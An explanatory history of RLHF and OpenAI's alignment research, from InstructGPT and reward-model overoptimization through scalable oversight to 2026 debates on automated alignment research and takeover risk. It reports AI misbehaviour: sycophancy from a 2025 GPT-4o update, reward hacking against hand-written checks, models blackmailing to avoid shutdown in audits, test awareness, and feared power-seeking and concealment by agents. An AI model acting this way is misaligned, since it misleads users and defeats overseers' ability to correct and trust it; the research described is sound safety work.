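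Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 received a "few-shot" prompt, which puts worked examples before the request. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour competing to find the best few-shot prompt. The test prompts had been written for instruction-following models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

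On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The evidence that it was more truthful in general is weaker. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Ouyang and colleagues report in their overview that InstructGPT gave truthful, informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In their detailed results, however, they describe the improvement as small, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than its GPT-3 counterpart.

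InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request it was no better, and when told to be toxic it was much worse. It also did not improve on GPT-3 in two tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues thought the model's greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually obeyed harmful instructions. Their guidelines had encouraged this by telling labelers to put helpfulness first while collecting training data. In the final evaluation, they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

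Some of the milder faults also seem to come from the model doing what labelers rewarded. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspected this came from telling labelers to reward humility. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories, probably because few training prompts contained a false premise.

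Encouragingly, InstructGPT often followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, even though over 96% of its training data was in English and very little of it involved code. Ouyang and colleagues showed this with selected examples but did not measure it.

### Whose preferences

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to do the labeling. It chose them with a screening test that covered how well they recognized sensitive content and how often their rankings matched the researchers'. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, about three quarters were under 35 and nearly 90% had a university degree. The largest national groups among them were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%).

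These labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A second group, which had produced no training data and taken no screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had been trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. They could hardly have been much more accurate, since the labelers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. The second group came from the same two companies as the first, so its preferences show only that the model had not been fitted to a few individuals.

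InstructGPT was trained to follow the preferences of the labelers, of the researchers who wrote their instructions and settled hard cases, and of the customers whose prompts the researchers used. Ouyang and colleagues were careful not to call these preferences "human values". Most of the customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees' contacts. Usually only one labeler judged each comparison, which hid disagreements. The researchers also noted that the average preference may be the wrong target when a text mainly affects a minority.

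### The release, and a mistake about mode collapse

On January 27, 2022, after a year of beta testing, InstructGPT became the default on OpenAI's API. OpenAI called it the first use of its alignment research in a product. In a footnote that few readers noticed, OpenAI said that the deployed models used the same human feedback data but a "similar but slightly different" training method.

Later that year a researcher writing as janus reported that the outputs of one of these models, text-davinci-002, had lost much of their variety, a problem known as mode collapse. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, the model strongly favored 97. Janus originally blamed RLHF in the title of the post, now called *Mysteries of mode collapse*, but then learned that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI soon explained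 that it had used a method called FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7, without any RL against a reward model. Leike said the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models, so some of the behavior may have come from a model that did use RLHF.

The next model, text-davinci-003, did use RLHF, as Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explained. A researcher at the safety company Conjecture tried janus's prompts on it, and *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that the fixation on 97 was gone. One commenter was unconvinced, because text-davinci-003 kept writing rhyming, greeting-card verse whatever the request, while its predecessor could still vary. The commenter pointed out that measuring variety one word at a time can miss this, since a model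 may have many ways to phrase each sentence and still end every story at a wedding party. *Generative AI mode collapse* treats the loss of variety as a side effect of preference training generally, including instruction tuning. This explanation fits the evidence better than janus's first account or the view that RLHF is not to blame.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, days after text-davinci-003. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, led the team that built it. He had invented PPO, the RL algorithm used for InstructGPT, and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. ChatGPT was not the alignment team's project, although that team supplied the method and much of the experience.

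OpenAI's launch announcement said ChatGPT was trained by the same procedure as InstructGPT. The main change was in the data, for which trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. In Patel's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman said this kind of training narrows a model that can imitate anyone on the internet into one helpful character. Early versions falsely told users that they had sent an email or called an Uber. About 30 examples of the model explaining what it could not do were enough to fix this, and the fix also applied to abilities the examples didn't mention.

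### Measuring overoptimization

The summarization project had already found that optimizing too hard against a reward model makes the output worse. Measuring this effect precisely would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a simulated judge in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The judge was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model and whose scores they treated as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used these labels to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and measured how its gold score changed.

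They optimized in two ways. One was RL. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favorite. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, so that d measures how far the model has moved. The gold score R, starting from zero, closely followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β ln d)

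Roughly, α is how quickly real quality rises at first and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. As an invented example for the first formula, let α be 1 and β be 0.1. The gold score is then d(1 − 0.1d), which is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It is back to 1.6 at d = 8, and at d = 10 the model is no better than at the start. The proxy score keeps rising well past the peak, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees steady progress.

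The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons allowed more optimization before quality fell, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more. The KL penalty acted like stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score for a given distance moved, although Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings.

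The gold judge was consistent, and the experiment counted whatever it scored highly as good. The experiment therefore measures how a proxy departs from its judge, but not mistakes by the judge, like those made by the people who watched the 2017 robot hand. The rise and fall has held up, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites the same curve in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

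OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which it withdrew within days because the update flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In this case the proxy had got worse, whereas Gao and colleagues had optimized a fixed proxy too far. The measured score looked fine in both cases, and OpenAI's tests with users had favored the update.

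### Did RLHF mainly speed up AI?

ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, and some people who worried about AI risk came to see RLHF as a mistake. They complained that a safety team had removed the main obstacle to selling language models. Christiano answered in January 2023 with *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers can't productively study the harder problems until someone has built the basic solution, and that debate and recursive reward modeling use the same techniques. He also thought that holding back RLHF would only hide how capable the models were, leading to a more abrupt jump later. In a footnote he added afterwards, he guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

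Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared, disagreed. He thought ChatGPT's effect was like adding about $10 billion to AI investment, and that most of its success came from RLHF. Christiano found the figure absurd, but could accept it once he learned that Habryka meant $10 billion out of $200–500 billion a year across the whole industry. They disagreed less than it had first seemed. Christiano guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen.

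It remained unclear how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought that supervised training on good conversations would have had much the same effect, and that ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and people had not noticed how good language models already were. The FeedME models give his view some support, since OpenAI sold them as its default for most of 2022. The InstructGPT results are evidence against it, because labelers preferred InstructGPT to a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time. But FeedME also learned from highly rated outputs, so it was probably stronger than that baseline. Habryka's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023 and which he believed had been trained without RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, noting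 that it repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not.

Christiano also defended the work by arguing that someone else would have done it. He thought Schulman, an RL specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was himself motivated by safety, and that Anthropic, the only other company he counted as having its own RLHF system, employed many of the same people. DeepMind had also used the method by then, but Irving had moved there from OpenAI, so there was no independent case to settle the matter. The method is so simple that someone would almost certainly have developed it eventually, but nobody can say how much later.

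If others would soon have built RLHF, the work's benefit was also smaller, because the team gained only a head start on the research that was supposed to follow. Christiano admitted that most of this follow-up work did not go well with GPT-3. He had expected debate and the splitting of tasks to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than those they turned out to need. He called this the most compelling argument against the work's impact, because the team could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. He also thought the stronger case for harm was that safety-minded people had helped train large language models at all.

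### Limits, and RLHF's place in 2026

Stephen Casper and more than 30 co-authors published the fullest catalog of RLHF's weaknesses in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They separated problems that better engineering might solve from those that can't be fully solved within RLHF. The second group includes problems with human feedback and with the reward function: people can't judge difficult work well and are easily misled, and one reward function can't represent a society whose members disagree. A reward model can also generalize wrongly from correct labels, and a model trained with correct rewards may still behave badly in new situations. Casper and his colleagues advised developers to treat RLHF as one safeguard among several.

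Developers still use human preferences for qualities that no program can score, such as tone, tact and whether an answer is useful. But much of the growth in RL has come from tasks with results a program can check, such as whether a proof is valid or code passes its tests. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the company Baseten, described the current recipe as transformers (the standard design for language models) plus RL, with developers building ever more environments for models to practice in. Automated checks can grade millions of attempts without the fatigue or susceptibility to flattery of human raters. But people write these checks by hand, so a model can learn to pass them without doing the job, much as the CoastRunners boat collected points without finishing the race.

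## 2021–2023: AI help for human judges, and the plan to automate alignment research

InstructGPT's labelers could usually tell a good answer from a bad one by reading it. Leike's team expected later models to produce work that people could not judge just by reading it, such as large codebases or scientific papers. So in 2021 and 2022, alongside InstructGPT, the team trained models to help human judges.

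### Recursive reward modeling

The guiding idea was recursive reward modeling, which Leike had brought from DeepMind. As *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes it, people first use ordinary human feedback to train a model on a task they can judge without help. That model then helps them judge a second model's work on a harder task. Their assisted judgments train the second model, which can help them judge a third, and so on.

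If the goal were to train a model to write fantasy novels, people would take far too long to read and grade every draft, but assistant models could summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how each character develops. These tasks are easier than writing a novel, so people can train the assistants first. Leike and his co-authors saw this as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling instead of imitation.

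The scheme assumes that judging a piece of work is easier than producing it. A bare yes-or-no answer is as hard to check as to find, but Leike and his co-authors thought that also asking for an explanation would usually make checking easier than answering. The people in charge must also think of everything that needs checking, because training can push any aspect they neglect in an arbitrary direction. Nobody knew whether small mistakes by one model would grow into larger ones in the next.

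### Books and web pages

The team's first large test was summarizing whole novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarize short sections of a book, then to summarize those summaries, until one remained. Labelers could judge each step without reading the book, which made each piece of training data more than 50 times cheaper. In the final test, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but their average was well below that of human-written ones. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events, and mistakes built up from level to level. When summarizing one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, the model turned a request for a character's hand in a dance into a proposal of marriage. During training, labelers compared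 each summary only with the text the model had been given. At the higher levels that text was itself made up of summaries, so they could not see such a mistake.

To help labelers judge answers to factual questions, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 to search the web, collect passages and write an answer that cites them. Labelers could then check claims against the quoted sources instead of researching the subject themselves. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Labelers preferred its answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues warned that this training rewards a model for picking sources that labelers find convincing, even when those sources misrepresent the evidence, and suggested debate as a remedy.

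### Models that criticize their own answers

In the book and web projects, people still had to spot the flaws themselves. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to point out flaws for them.

The task was to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the model described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom is in a video game. Labelers wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries for about 2,000 passages, along with example critiques. OpenAI then used supervised fine-tuning to train a single model to write summaries, say whether a summary had a flaw, describe the flaw, judge whether a critique was helpful, and revise the summary. Using one model for all these tasks gave the critic access to whatever the writer had learned.

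In the main experiment, labelers listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those with help found about 50% more flaws. On summaries written by the model itself, labelers found a flaw 54% of the time when working alone and 78% of the time with help, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

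Most of the additional flaws were minor, typically something the summary had left out. To check whether labelers might also have been accepting bad suggestions, Saunders and colleagues had some labelers write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. Other labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with help, each with a margin of about five points. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the critiques made with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those made without it. The help therefore did let labelers find more real flaws, although they still missed more than half of the planted ones.

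#### Larger models

In this experiment, models' critiques improved along with their answers, even though more capable models make subtler mistakes. Labelers found no flaw in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with under 15% for the weakest. When a summary did have a flaw, larger models were more likely to describe it helpfully. They could also use critiques to improve their own summaries, which small models could not do.

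The trend was less clear on four artificial tasks, including addition and alphabetizing, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think it was fundamental. Even the best model's critiques were considerably less helpful than human-written ones.

#### Flaws a model detects but does not state

A model might also detect a flaw without describing it. To look for this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model criticized both answers, a person judged how serious each valid criticism was, and they kept the answer with the less serious criticisms. If the first method picks better answers, the model is responding to something that its critiques leave out.

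On summaries, the first way picked better answers, and its advantage was about the same for small and large models. The same happened on a logic puzzle, while critiques did better on addition and a reading test. A gap can exist without the model concealing anything. The model might recognize the writing style of a labeler who often makes mistakes without having found any particular mistake. But critiques can't help people with flaws that a model can't put into words. Saunders and colleagues noted that this may be a core difficulty of alignment. It was also the subject of the first technical report from Christiano's ARC, on "eliciting latent knowledge".

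The experiment's main weakness was that the task was easy. Labelers needed about ten minutes at most, so the results show that critiques help people find flaws they could have found with more care, but provide little evidence about work that people can't judge at all. OpenAI later moved to a more realistic task. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models to critique computer code. People preferred the models' critiques of naturally occurring errors to human critiques 63% of the time, although the models sometimes invented bugs.

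### Checking each step

Another way to make judging easier is to look at the reasoning as well as the answer. A model can reach the right answer to a math problem through two mistakes that cancel out, and a reward based only on the answer (outcome supervision) will reinforce both mistakes. Process supervision instead gives feedback on each step of the reasoning.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which Leike co-authored, compared the two. Labelers marked 800,000 steps in solutions written by a version of GPT-4, and a reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct. It scored a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities, so a solution with ten steps at 95% each would score 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For each test problem, GPT-4 wrote many solutions and the reward model picked one.

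The process-supervised reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. The outcome-supervised model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On science and mathematics exams released too recently to be in GPT-4's training data, the process-supervised model scored 72.9% and the outcome-supervised model 63.8%. The two models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller test on identical solutions, using the large process-supervised model in place of human labelers. Process supervision again did clearly better than outcome supervision.

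In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI also claimed a benefit for alignment, because the method trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse. The experiment did not test this, because it used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Process supervision also needs someone who can recognize a bad step, so obfuscated arguments would be a problem here, as they had been for debate.

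### The August 2022 plan

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike, Schulman and Jeff Wu, combined this work into a strategy with three parts: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI, and training them to do alignment research. They did not expect RLHF to be enough to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Their main approach to the second part was recursive reward modeling, and they listed the book, web and critique projects as examples.

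The third and most ambitious pillar was to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. Nobody knew of an alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and the team thought finding one was probably very hard, so they proposed to let the system look for it. Human researchers would gradually move from doing research to reviewing the system's work.

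The plan depends on the claim that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, especially with AI help. Leike and his co-authors also argued that the system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, which should make it easier to align than a general or superhuman one. Language models seemed well suited because they had already learned a great deal about human values and did not pursue goals of their own. The point about goals is weaker now that developers use large amounts of RL to turn language models into agents.

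The post listed five limitations:

- It gave too little weight to robustness and interpretability, in which OpenAI was underinvesting.
- AI assistance could amplify subtle biases or weaknesses in the assistant.
- If AI changed abruptly, lessons from models like InstructGPT might not carry over.
- The hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with the training signal.
- The least capable models that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous unless properly aligned.

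#### Does the helper have to be aligned first?

The last limitation threatens the whole plan, because people would have to solve alignment before getting any AI help with it. Leike has defended the plan on his Substack since 2022. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he replies that people need a model they can trust to do alignment research as well as they do, and don't have to align a superintelligence directly. He says they will be able to understand the model's work because alignment research is their own field. He also argues that if people could eventually work out how to align superintelligence, so could this model.

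A commenter on the post questions whether people could check such work. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, while copies of one model tend to make the same ones. Research also involves too many small judgments for anyone to review, such as which results to plot or which patterns deserve a second look. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times, which would catch accidents but not errors of judgment that every copy shares.

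#### Will it speed up capabilities first?

Alignment research and research to make AI more capable both consist largely of writing code and running experiments, so a model that can do one can probably do the other. Capabilities research also has far more people and money. Leike partly concedes the problem, writing that AI has begun to automate AI research and that people might not have much time to work out how to align superintelligence. But he argues that alignment researchers also gain a great deal, because they spend most of their time on engineering that models can take over. In an informal poll at Anthropic, where he now works, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. This is good evidence that the tools help alignment research, but it doesn't address whether they help capabilities research more.

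### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI absorbed the alignment team into a larger group called Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI promised the group 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and set a goal of working out how to align superintelligence within four years. The group first aimed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, the third pillar of the 2022 plan. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the group. Leike complained that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety.

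### How the plan looks in 2026

Leike's January post contains good news about how current models behave and bad news about supervising harder work. Anthropic measures misbehavior with an AI auditor, which puts a model in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown it could avoid by harming someone, and tries to make it misbehave. Another model grades the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the best of them. Fairly simple additions to the training data had nearly eliminated one worrying group of behaviors, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down.

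Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, but he thinks this explains only a small part of the improvement. More importantly, the audits cover behavior that people can still read and understand, which he describes as alignment "on easy mode".

Anthropic's scalable oversight researchers spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear way to check an answer, and made little progress. Leike does not know why, but guesses that the fuzzy tasks for which they had reliable labels did not benefit from reasoning. Recursive reward modeling was meant for this kind of work, so the result counts against the second pillar, though one company's year of attempts is not conclusive. Leike thinks the third pillar can still work, because progress in many areas of alignment research can be measured.

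#### Automated researchers against human ones

An August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship program tested AI on this kind of measurable research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to fix one fault at a time in a small language model. The ten faults included deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and hid one test of each fault from the agents.

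The agents' leading methods beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten faults, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on larger models. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. In an example that Anthropic highlighted, Claude closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while methods from six researchers closed 20%. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

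Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. But an agent costs about $4 an hour and a person $150, so the agents would be useful even if they were no better than the humans.

The study is strong evidence that AI can already do alignment research when a benchmark can score the result. It does not test the 2022 claim that people can evaluate research more easily than they can produce it, because the study used benchmarks for evaluation. Chen and colleagues chose these faults because benchmarks could score them, and contrasted them with problems such as scalable oversight, where a human judge could miss an automated researcher's errors.

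#### Christiano's warnings

The team's first leader has become more alarmed. In September, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He worried that AI could soon automate AI research and improve itself very quickly. He also worried that developers train agents to get as much reward as possible, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they had done. He thought recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical possibility. His view was more pessimistic than Leike's in January.

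By November Christiano's estimates were higher. He put the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In a lecture in Toronto, he called the past three to six months "extremely alarming" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). He also said there was a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI misalignment would prevent people from living normally (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*). This covers more kinds of harm than a takeover, so it does not contradict the 10%. He had said in September that his numbers were personal beliefs and did not come from a precise model. The estimates are an informed judgment about how much time is left, and can't show whether automated alignment research will work.

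But Christiano has not given up on the idea. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that he hopes AI systems will find the answer while AI is rapidly improving itself. Leike also expects AI to do most of the work, but describes a fairly continuous transition in which people can keep adjusting their safeguards. Christiano thinks that once AI research is fully automated, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade. He wants AI companies to stop working on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If China stole them, he thinks, the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.
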